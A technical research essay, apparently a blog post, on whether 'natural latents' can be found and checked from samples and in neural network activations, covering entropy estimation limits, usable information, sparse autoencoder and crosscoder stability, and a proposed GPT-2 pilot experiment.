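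The method needs A and U to be far from singular. Strong redundancy helps, because if each value of X1 indicates one value of Λ, U is close to a relabelling of the identity matrix. In the parity model, by contrast, a single random bit gives no information about the running parity. The method can't be applied to the two hidden-bit constructions because their observables have exponentially many values, which makes A too large to write down. Mossel and Roch's guarantee also assumes that the model holds exactly, whereas a natural latent may leave some dependence unexplained.

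The difficulty also depends on the kind of sampling. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) considers a learner who can choose the beginning of a sequence and draw continuations of it, and shows that noisy parity meets its conditions for efficient learning. To find the secret subset, the learner fixes the n random bits, draws the label many times and takes the majority to remove the noise. The learner then flips one bit and repeats the process. If the majority changes, that bit's position belongs to the subset.

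The ability to fix some values and sample the rest would defeat both constructions. In the encrypted example, the searcher chooses r, fixes X1, sets the first part of X2 to f(r), and samples the remaining bit, which equals h(r) XOR b. Because the searcher chose r, it can compute h(r) and recover b. Passively recorded data doesn't allow this kind of sampling, but a simulator or a generative model might.

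### What can samples certify about a candidate?

Checking a proposed latent from samples requires estimating its entropies, and the number of samples needed depends on how many values the variables can take.

Valiant and Valiant (2010), in *Estimating the unseen*, showed that about k / log k samples are enough to estimate the entropy of a distribution over k values to any fixed accuracy, and a companion paper proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how the number depends on the accuracy. With natural logarithms, an error of ε requires a number of samples proportional to the larger of

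(log k)² / ε² and k / (ε log k).

The head counts in Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips have about a million possible combinations, so an accuracy of 0.14 bits (ε = 0.1) would take around 700,000 pairs of batches, up to a constant factor. For the raw sequence of 2,000 flips, the formula gives a sample count with about 600 digits. These requirements apply to someone who assumes nothing about the distribution. Carol needs far less data because she knows that only the head counts matter and that they come from one unknown bias.

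The obvious estimate, which uses the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, is worse still. Wu and Yang show that it needs more than k samples. Suppose X1 and X2 each have 1,000 equally likely values and are independent, so they share zero bits of information. The estimate would average about 0.8 bits with a million samples and 0.07 bits with ten million.

When no value of either observable repeats in the data, the estimate is meaningless. Each value of X1 appears with exactly one value of any deterministic latent, so every such latent seems perfectly redundant. Each value of X1 also appears with only one value of X2, so the observables seem to determine each other. With a million samples, a latent that takes two values equally often would appear to have redundancy errors of zero and a mediation error of about 19 bits, whatever the true errors are.

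Some difficulties remain even with better estimates. The pair of strings that match only in their first half, now with 2,000 bits each, shows which parts of the check are possible. Suppose a searcher with a million samples proposes the shared half as a candidate.

The redundancy condition is easy to check. If the first halves match in all the samples, we can be 95% confident that they disagree at most three times in a million. Even if each disagreement left all 1,000 bits unknown, the uncertainty about the candidate given one string would be only about 0.003 bits. For less obvious candidates, we can train a model to predict Λ from X1 and measure its average log loss on fresh data. Apart from sampling error, this loss is an upper limit on H(Λ | X1), so a low loss is evidence of redundancy, but a high loss is inconclusive because a better predictor might exist.

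It is much harder to show how much information the candidate carries. The first halves never repeat in a million samples, as expected if they are random strings of 1,000 bits. But strings drawn from a fixed list of 10¹⁵ would almost certainly not repeat either, and they would have at most 50 bits of entropy.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a lower bound on mutual information, and that for every distribution the bound is correct with probability at least 99%. Then, for any distribution and N of at least 50, it will report a value of at most

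2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. The result is in nats, so a million samples can't certify more than about 47 bits. Certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular neural estimator needs only a polynomial number of samples.

This limit matters little for a latent with a few bits of entropy. The mediation condition is harder to check because it requires evidence that no dependence remains. In our example, the second halves look unrelated, but one could be a scrambled copy of the other, produced by applying a fixed random permutation of all 1,000-bit strings. If no string repeats, the samples look exactly the same as if the halves were independent. The candidate's mediation error could be zero or 1,000 bits, and no amount of computation on a million samples could determine which.

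For observables this large, a searcher can therefore verify that two views agree about a latent but can't verify, without further assumptions, that the latent explains everything the views share. As a practical compromise, McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X1 without X2 and another to predict it from X2, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. The difference can be too high or too low, so it isn't a guaranteed bound, but it gave realistic values in their experiments. To estimate the mediation error this way, both models would also need to receive Λ.

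### Do the hard cases matter?

Each hard case above was built to be hard, and real data may be much easier. *Data Amplification* (2019) argues, for entropy, that distributions in practice are often simple, and that very few samples may be enough if most of the probability falls on a small part of the possible values. There is also no reason to expect a common cause in nature to be hidden behind a hard-core bit. Datasets do contain encrypted messages, but a search can treat them as noise, as any reader without the key would.

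Another, more basic reply to the encrypted example is that natural latents are meant to describe concepts that agents can share, and a latent that no agent can compute is useless to them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but doesn't limit how long that function takes to compute. If Alice uses b and Bob uses X1 as his mediator, b is a function of X1, but evaluating it could take Bob the age of the universe, so a definition that excluded b would lose nothing of practical value to him.

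Noisy parity is harder to dismiss because the latent would be useful to a bounded agent, but the agent can't find it from samples. Anyone who knows the secret subset can compute the shared bit almost instantly and use it to predict one observable from the other. So a search may miss latents that other agents already use, if those agents learned of them in some other way.

These arguments make the hard cases less important, but they do not show that the search is easy on ordinary data. Guaranteeing that a search succeeds would require finding a property of the data that rules out this kind of hidden structure, and proving that the search works whenever the property holds. Mossel and Roch's determinant condition is such a property for hidden Markov models. No comparable condition appears to exist for natural latents in general.

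Limited computing power can also create natural latents. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader considered a closed room that was once colder on one side and has since reached an even temperature. Because physics is deterministic, the positions and velocities of the molecules still contain traces of the earlier state. An observer with unlimited computing power could find far more information shared between two chunks of the gas than their temperature and pressure, so temperature, the standard example of a natural latent, would not be a good mediator for that observer. It is a good mediator for us because we can't keep track of the rest.

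### Information for observers with limited computing power

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version of information that takes the observer into account. They start from a family V of prediction methods that the observer can use. The observer's uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average log loss that any method in the family achieves:

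H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who doesn't see X, and the usable information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method. If V is more limited, decrypting a message can increase usable information, although it never increases mutual information. Usable information can also depend on direction, because a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert.

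This definition reverses the result for the two candidates in the encrypted example when V is the set of efficient predictors. The table gives the errors in bits.

| Latent | Observer | Mediation error | Uncertainty given either observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit b | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |
| Shared bit b | Efficient | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | Efficient | 0 | 0 |

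For an efficient observer, the constant is the natural latent and b fails the redundancy condition. If f has a secret key that makes it easy to reverse, as the RSA encryption function does, someone who holds the key can reverse f just as the unlimited observer can. An agent with the key and an agent without it would then have different natural latents for the same data, because they can compute different things.

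Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that if the log-probabilities are bounded and V is not too complex, the error of an estimate from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's result because the estimate covers only the dependence that methods in V can exploit. In the example of the scrambled second halves, no method in a reasonable V can undo the scrambling, so the usable dependence is close to zero.

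*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas by looking for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, counting both the program and the data encoded with it. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to an observer with that time limit. The length of the program is the "epiplexity", which measures the structure that the observer can learn. When a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

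*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the definition of Xu and colleagues and a version for single examples, which is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring its input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) is more directly relevant here. It uses a conditional form, which measures how much one variable helps an observer predict another when the observer already has a third.

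Nobody appears to have restated the natural latent conditions in these terms, though the parts are available. The mediation error could be

H_V(X2 | Λ) − H_V(X2 | Λ, X1),

along with the same expression with X1 and X2 swapped, and the redundancy errors could be H_V(Λ | X1) and H_V(Λ | X2). It is less clear which theorems would survive. The proof that a mediator determines a redund uses the chain rule for entropy, and Finzi and colleagues point out that the corresponding rule fails in general for time-bounded entropy.

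One way around this is to define mediation by tests. M is a bounded mediator if someone who knows its value can efficiently generate X1 and X2 separately, and no efficient test can distinguish the generated pair from the real pair, even when given M. Temperature plausibly qualifies, because one can draw random states for two chunks of gas at a given temperature that nobody could distinguish from the real chunks. Suppose also that two quickly computable functions, g1(X1) and g2(X2), give the same answer 99% of the time, and that this answer is the redund.

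Someone who knows M can then compute the redund by generating a value of X1 and applying g1 to it. The result matches g2(X2) about 99% of the time. In generated data, X1 and X2 are independent given M, so applying g1 to a second generated X1 matches g2(X2) exactly as often as applying it to the first. That rate must be about 99%, as in the real data, because otherwise we could distinguish generated data from real data by checking for matches. For the same reason, replacing the generated X2 with the real one can't noticeably change the rate.

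This version guarantees that Bob can translate his latent into Alice's in a reasonable time, which the original theorem does not. However, it requires Bob to be able to generate realistic observables from his latent, and it measures errors as rates of disagreement instead of in bits. It also takes the latents as given. A reader who reviewed *Natural Latents: The Math* hoped for a theorem about finding latents, showing that a particular kind of bounded agent, with enough data and computing power, will learn a model whose parts correspond to the real structure of its environment and stay fixed as more data arrives.

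## Could the search run on large datasets and neural network activations?

Choosing the observables is a bigger obstacle than computing power. The simplest test takes days on one processor core for a dataset with 10,000 variables, and a first experiment on a small language model would take minutes of computing. But the definition of a natural latent takes the observables X1, ..., Xn as given. One can divide a large dataset or a network's activations into observables in many ways, and different divisions can have different natural latents.

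### Searching for triples

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes the only published method for searching a whole dataset, which is to look for three variables that each mediate between the other two. This test is easy to run because the recorded variables themselves serve as latents. The program computes the three mediation errors of every triple and keeps the triples whose errors are all small.

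Ten thousand variables form about 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples. Suppose each variable is binary and the dataset has 100,000 samples. The eight-cell table for a triple can be computed from the counts for single variables and pairs plus one new count, the number of samples in which all three variables equal 1. A computer can process 64 samples at once, so this count takes about 1,600 steps. At a billion steps per second, the whole search takes about three days on one core. Some of the feature dictionaries described below have 131,072 variables, which form over 2,000 times as many triples, so the same search would take a week on 1,000 cores.

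We can avoid most of this work. For any three variables A, B and C,

I(A; B) − I(A; B | C) = I(A; C) − I(A; C | B) = I(B; C) − I(B; C | A).

If all three errors are below 0.01 bits, the three pairwise mutual informations lie within 0.01 bits of one another, so either all three pairs are dependent or none are. Three unrelated variables also pass the test, but that result is uninformative. The program can therefore compute the mutual information of all 50 million pairs, then examine only triples in which every pair is clearly dependent. If each variable has 20 strong partners, at most about 630,000 triples remain.

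The original plan was to compute a deterministic latent from each triple that passed. The proof meant to justify this failed, but Lorell's later theorem provides the justification. If a triple's errors sum to ε, then for any two of its variables, some grouping of their values has a total error of at most a fixed multiple of ε.

The test misses latents that no single variable records accurately. Suppose three sensors report a hidden bit and each is wrong 10% of the time. Any two share 0.32 bits, and 0.09 bits of that dependence remains once we know the third. The three errors sum to 0.27 bits, only slightly better than the 0.32 bits for a constant. But with 300 such sensors in three groups of 100, the majority vote of each group is almost never wrong, and the three votes pass the test almost perfectly. The dataset therefore contains a good natural latent, but over groups of variables rather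 than single variables. If the 300 sensors are in a list of 10,000 variables, nothing marks them as belonging together. CorEx could propose such groups, since it sorts variables by what they have in common.

### Dogs, subsets and atoms

Grouping raises another difficulty because every subset of the data may have its own latent. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's posts gave the example of a collection of dogs. All the dogs share the general properties of dogs, but one subset may have a latent such as the general properties of grey dogs with three legs. A collection of a thousand dogs has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, and no AI system could learn a separate concept for each, so the reader asked which ones it would learn.

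There are far fewer different latents than subsets. A random half of the dogs has nearly the same statistics as the whole collection, so it gives nearly the same latent. Choosing a subset by a rule doesn't add the rule as a latent either. Among grey dogs, for example, greyness is constant, so it carries no information. A subset gives a new latent only if it also differs systematically in some other way, as it would if grey dogs were unusually heavy. Clustering algorithms also have many possible groupings to choose from, but on many datasets they settle on a small number of solutions, even from different starting points. The list of candidate latents is therefore manageable. A search could rank them by how much dependence they explain, but nobody has shown that a trained network would rank them in the same way.

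Another objection is that a single observable can be too small to reveal the latent. We can't tell from the state of one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails strong redundancy over atoms. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. The researchers behind the theory accepted both points and suggested an intermediate condition, that most random subsets of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. They hoped to prove that a latent with this property must also explain most of the dependence among the atoms.

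They had already found that the simplest version of this claim fails, because one can encode a secret so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. They thought such codes required variables with exponentially large entropy, so limiting the size of the variables might make the claim true. But a scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979 needs only about ten bits per variable. In this example, the 1,000 variables are the values of a random polynomial of degree 19, modulo 1,009, at the points 1 to 1,000, and the secret is its value at 0. Any 20 variables determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while any 19 reveal nothing about it. Yet knowing the secret explains none of the dependence among the variables, because 19 of them together with the secret still determine all the others.

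The claim might still hold for the largest latent that most small subsets reveal, even though it doesn't hold for every such latent. In the example, any 20 variables also determine the whole polynomial, which explains all the dependence.

Random subsets may also be the wrong kind to use. A reader pointed out that a continuous passage from a book reveals far more about the topic than the same number of letters picked at random, so the search needs information about which variables are neighbours. For a machine with several moving parts, by contrast, a few atoms from different parts may reveal more about its overall state than many atoms from one part. The same reader suggested building concepts in layers, with molecules defined over atoms, tissues over molecules and dogs over body parts, but said this did not quite work yet.

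Another proposal is to specify, for each latent, which sets of variables must be enough to recover it. This covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything between them. But the number of possible conditions grows from 166 for four variables to 7,828,352 for six, so in practice someone has to choose a few sensible groupings using knowledge of the data, such as position in space or order in time.

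### Possible observables in a neural network

A neural network offers at least five choices of observables. The table shows what the two conditions would mean for each.

| Observables | Mediation | Redundancy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | Given Λ, the neurons vary independently across inputs | One neuron, or a small set, reveals Λ | Single neurons usually reveal little |
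| Layers of one network | Given Λ, one layer gives no further information about another | Each layer reveals Λ | Each layer is computed from the one before |
| Token positions or passages | Given Λ, the activations for separate passages are independent | Each passage reveals Λ | Attention copies information between positions |
| Inputs of one class | Given Λ, the activations for different members are independent | A batch of members reveals Λ | Each class supplies only one value of Λ |
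| One input in several models | Given Λ, one model's activations give no further information about another's | Each model reveals Λ | The input itself meets both conditions |

Neurons raise the same difficulty as atoms. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues) found a degree of "diffuse redundancy" within layers, a property of random subsets of neurons above a threshold size. This resembles the 2% condition more than strong or weak redundancy, so a search over neurons should probably use random blocks of neurons as its observables.

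The triples test is almost meaningless for layers, although their natural order makes them look attractive. In an ordinary feedforward network, a middle layer always mediates between an earlier and a later one, because the later layer receives information about the input only through it. Any such network would therefore meet the test's mediation condition, whether or not it had been trained.

If all the inputs come from one class, such as dogs, the observables would be two batches of dog photographs, and the latent would be something like the general properties of dogs. Thousands of dog photographs still provide only one value of the latent, as do repeated rolls of one die. Estimating how the two batches vary together therefore requires many classes. A dataset with 1,000 classes provides only 1,000 values of the latent, however many images each class contains.

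The search could also use checkpoints of the same network from different stages of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a shared set of features on several checkpoints of one language model to see when linguistic features appear. Agreement between checkpoints is weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained models, because each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before and may keep a feature for that reason alone.

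### The input is a trivial natural latent

Comparing several models on the same input seems closest to the original problem of translating between two agents. But if we apply the definition of a natural latent exactly, the latent is the input itself.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, transformer language models never give two different texts the same internal representations. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the exact text from the activations in time proportional to the text's length.

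Suppose two such models read the same text T. T can be recovered from either model's activations, so it satisfies redundancy exactly. T also determines both sets of activations, so it satisfies mediation exactly. By the uniqueness theorem, every other exact deterministic natural latent contains the same information as T.

Approximate latents are no more informative. Any function Λ of the text T has zero redundancy error, because each model determines the text and therefore Λ. Its mediation error is H(T) − H(Λ). With a million equally likely passages, H(T) is 19.9 bits, so a label that sorts the passages into eight equally common topics has a mediation error of 16.9 bits. A label that sorts them into eight equal groups at random has the same errors, so the exact conditions can't distinguish a meaningful concept from an arbitrary one.

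This is a case of a more general problem with measuring information in deterministic networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in networks with smoothly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant, equal to the input's entropy, for discrete ones. Earlier studies sorted the activations into bins before estimating this quantity, and the binning produced the rise and fall they reported during training.

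To see how binning creates such changes, suppose 1,024 equally likely inputs produce activations spaced evenly between −1 and 1. The true mutual information is 10 bits. We would measure 2 bits with bins of width 1/2 and 6 bits with bins of width 1/32. If training then doubles the neuron's weights, the 6-bit measurement rises to 7 bits, although the neuron distinguishes the same inputs as before.

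*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the binned values reflect how far apart the representations lie, which is useful for studying how a network groups its inputs. But if a search used these values as errors, the latents it found would depend on the bin width.

Adding random noise to each activation makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the network's weights. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) trains its networks with this noise, so the noise is part of how they work. That isn't possible for a language model that has already been trained, and adding the noise afterwards makes the result depend on how much noise the researcher chose.

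Two approaches avoid the problem without retraining. One replaces exact information with usable information, which counts only what a specified family of predictors can extract. A linear predictor, for example, may find a topic in the activations even if it can't reconstruct the text. What counts as usable depends on the choice of predictors, since SIPIT shows that an observer who can run the model and a suitable algorithm may recover the entire text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies recovery by gradient-based search and also treats efficient computation as the main difficulty, since the activations already determine the text.

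The other approach is to give the observables different inputs. If X1 contains the activations for one passage of a document and X2 those for another, neither determines the other's text. They share only properties of the whole document, such as its language or topic, just as two batches of flips of the same coin share only the coin's bias. The passages must go through the model separately, because otherwise attention could carry details from the first passage into the second's activations.

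### Checking a candidate by statistics or by mechanism

For a model like Llama, Wentworth advised finding a candidate signal by any available method and then checking it. A reader asked whether to check it by running independence tests on many samples or by reasoning from how the model works. The reply was that this was a big open question.

Some conditions follow from the mechanism alone, so checking them requires no samples. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes that in a language model that reads from left to right, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. For every input, that text is therefore an exact mediator between those activations and everything that comes later.

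But most interesting conditions also depend on the data. Whether a feature for French and a feature for cookery tend to occur together depends on how many French recipes appear in the model's inputs, which its weights don't determine. A mechanistic check would therefore need a model of the inputs as well, and it could be slow. Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants*, proved that several questions about which changes to the input leave a network's representation unaffected are NP-hard, even to answer approximately. Their results apply to any architecture that can represent arbitrary functions. They concern symmetries rather than natural latents, but they suggest that reading a network's weights gives no general shortcut.

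A statistical check is easier than a mechanistic one, but it covers only the kind of data the searcher sampled. Even if two models agree on a label for a million random passages, an adversary could look for rare passages on which they disagree. The reader gave this concern as a reason to want mechanistic checks. Statistics are the only practical choice for a first experiment, but a mechanistic check would matter more once someone relied on a latent for safety.

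### Where candidates could come from

Candidate features most often come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

If these features were natural latents of the activations, we would expect different training runs to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on activations from one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features.

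Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same question feature by feature. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the seventh layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The model and dictionary size differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the higher figure is not evidence that the method has improved.

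Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable features harmed the autoencoder's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

However, the unstable features together spanned nearly the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. Each run divided that region along different directions. For example, a direction that points equally along three perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis. The matching rule would therefore call it a new feature, even if the new run's three directions together spanned the same space as the axes. The uniqueness theorem allows for this because it concerns information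 rather than coordinates. A search should therefore consider groups of features as candidates, as well as single features.

Stability across runs is still only a preliminary filter. All 96 autoencoders read activations from the same network, so their agreement shows that the training method gives repeatable results, but not that a second observable also reveals the feature.

Individual features also carry very little information. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. Whether such a feature is active carries about 0.04 bits per token, so an error threshold of 0.1 bits would accept anything, including a constant. A result is meaningful only if its errors are small relative to 0.04 bits.

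### Features shared between models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one dictionary whose features each have a direction in both models' activation spaces. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied a crosscoder to two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 131,072 features, about 200 of them active at a time, and 100 million pairs of matched tokens. The features accounted for 82% of the variance in the activations.

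They also tested whether the shared features could translate between the models. They took a direction in Llama that makes its answers more flattering, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made its answers similarly flattering. This is encouraging for translation between agents, although it tests a direction's effect on behaviour and not the two conditions.

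A shared feature may still fail redundancy. The standard crosscoder averages the signals from both models before computing which features are active, so a feature's value can depend on information that neither model contains alone. Checking redundancy would require predicting the feature's value from each model separately.

The training objective also favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two separately trained models with different architectures and found that the standard objective overestimates how much they share when their activations differ substantially. The paper counted 18,940 features as shared because their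 directions had a similar length in both models, but the features did not divide clearly into shared and exclusive groups, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff.

The universal sparse autoencoder comes closer to testing redundancy. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one on three vision models (DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify images). At each training step, it encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. A feature is useful for this only if one model's activations are enough to predict something about the others. They found shared features for colours, shapes, objects and parts of objects, and the features that the models shared most tended to be the most important for reconstruction.

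### What agreement between models leaves untested

Even perfect agreement between two models on a feature would show only that the feature is redundant, not that it mediates between them. Both models might detect whether a text is in French, but they also share information about its topic, tone and individual words, and knowing that the text is in French removes almost none of that dependence. A single feature can't mediate well between two whole networks, so the candidate latent has to be a large set of features.

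Explained variance isn't enough to determine whether such a set succeeds. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment, 18% of the variance remained unexplained. If the unexplained parts of the two models were independent, they wouldn't harm mediation. But if they were Gaussian, and each of 4,096 dimensions in one had a correlation of 0.1 with a matching dimension in the other, each pair would share 0.007 bits, and all the pairs together would share about 30 bits. A very weak correlation can therefore leave a large mediation error when it repeats across thousands of dimensions.

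A simple test could detect this by training a linear map from one model's remainders to the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken already trained a similar map between the two models' activations, to judge whether a feature was exclusive to one of them. In the example above, the map on the remainders would predict only 1% of the variance, but with enough data that would be detectable and would show that the shared features do not mediate. If the map predicted nothing, the remainders might still have a non-linear relationship.

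No published work appears to test the natural latent conditions on a trained network. The studies above measure reconstruction, similarity between directions, and the effects of changing activations, but none reports how much dependence remains between its observables once the features are known.

### A pilot experiment

A small test is computationally feasible if it uses separate passages as observables and reduces each one to a short summary. The test could use GPT-2 and a sparse autoencoder like those of Gerasimov and colleagues.

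1. Take 200,000 long documents. From each, select two passages of 256 tokens, separated by at least 500 tokens so that they don't share a sentence or a local quotation.
2. Run the passages through GPT-2 separately, and count how often each stable feature is active. At a rate of 0.44%, an average stable feature is active about once per passage.
3. Using half of the documents, sort the passages into 64 clusters with similar feature counts. Let C1 and C2 be the clusters of a document's two passages.
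4. Build the 64 × 64 table of C1 and C2 from the same half. Use its singular values and LatentSearch to propose latents with between two and 16 values, and convert each into a grouping of the values of C1.
5. Compute the errors of each proposed latent on the other half of the documents.

The last step divides 100,000 documents among 4,096 cells. With so few per cell, chance alone would create about 0.03 bits of apparent dependence between independent clusters. Pairing passages from different documents measures this effect, because any remaining dependence must be due to chance.

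The estimates in the table assume that a GPU performs 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second on the small model and 2 × 10¹⁴ on the larger ones.

| Task | Amount of work | Time or space |
|---|---|---|
| Run GPT-2 on 102 million tokens | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations | 9 minutes |
| Train one sparse autoencoder | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations | 5 minutes |
| Store the feature counts | 400,000 passages, 16,384 features | 6.6 gigabytes |
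| Search the table with LatentSearch | 1,000 starts of 1,000 updates | Minutes on a laptop |
| Optional: run Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations | 4.6 hours |
| Optional: train a crosscoder on them | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations | 1.8 hours |

Even if the computation took several times longer than estimated, the basic experiment would take an afternoon, and most of the expense would be the researcher's time. A handful of extra autoencoders would be enough to discard the least stable features, so there would be no need to repeat Gerasimov and colleagues' full study.

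The researcher should choose the criterion for success in advance. A reasonable criterion is a total error less than half that of the best trivial latent, meaning a constant or a copy of either cluster label. If eight equally common topics explained everything the passages share, the table would have eight singular values near 1 followed by a sharp drop, and the topic label would easily meet the criterion. A gradual decline in the singular values would suggest a continuous latent or none.

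Two comparisons would show whether the network contributes anything. The first repeats the experiment with word counts in place of features, since word counts may reveal the topic just as well. The second uses a copy of GPT-2 with random weights because, as Gerasimov and colleagues note, autoencoders trained on untrained networks can also produce features with plausible descriptions.

Using clusters can overstate the redundancy error and understate the mediation error. The full activations for the second passage reveal at least as much about Λ as C2 does, so if the redundancy error is small for the clusters, it is also small for the activations. But the full activations may share dependence that the clusters miss, so their mediation error can be larger but not smaller. A large mediation error for the clusters therefore rules out the latent for the activations too, while a small one shows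 only that the latent explains the dependence between the clusters.

The optional stage would test whether the two models agree, while ruling out the trivial solution of reconstructing a shared input. Let X1 be Llama's activations for the first passage and X2 be Qwen's activations for the second. Because the passages differ, reconstructing one doesn't reveal the other. If a latent proposed from Llama's clusters still had small errors, it would be a property of the documents that both models represent, and we would have found it without specifying it in advance.
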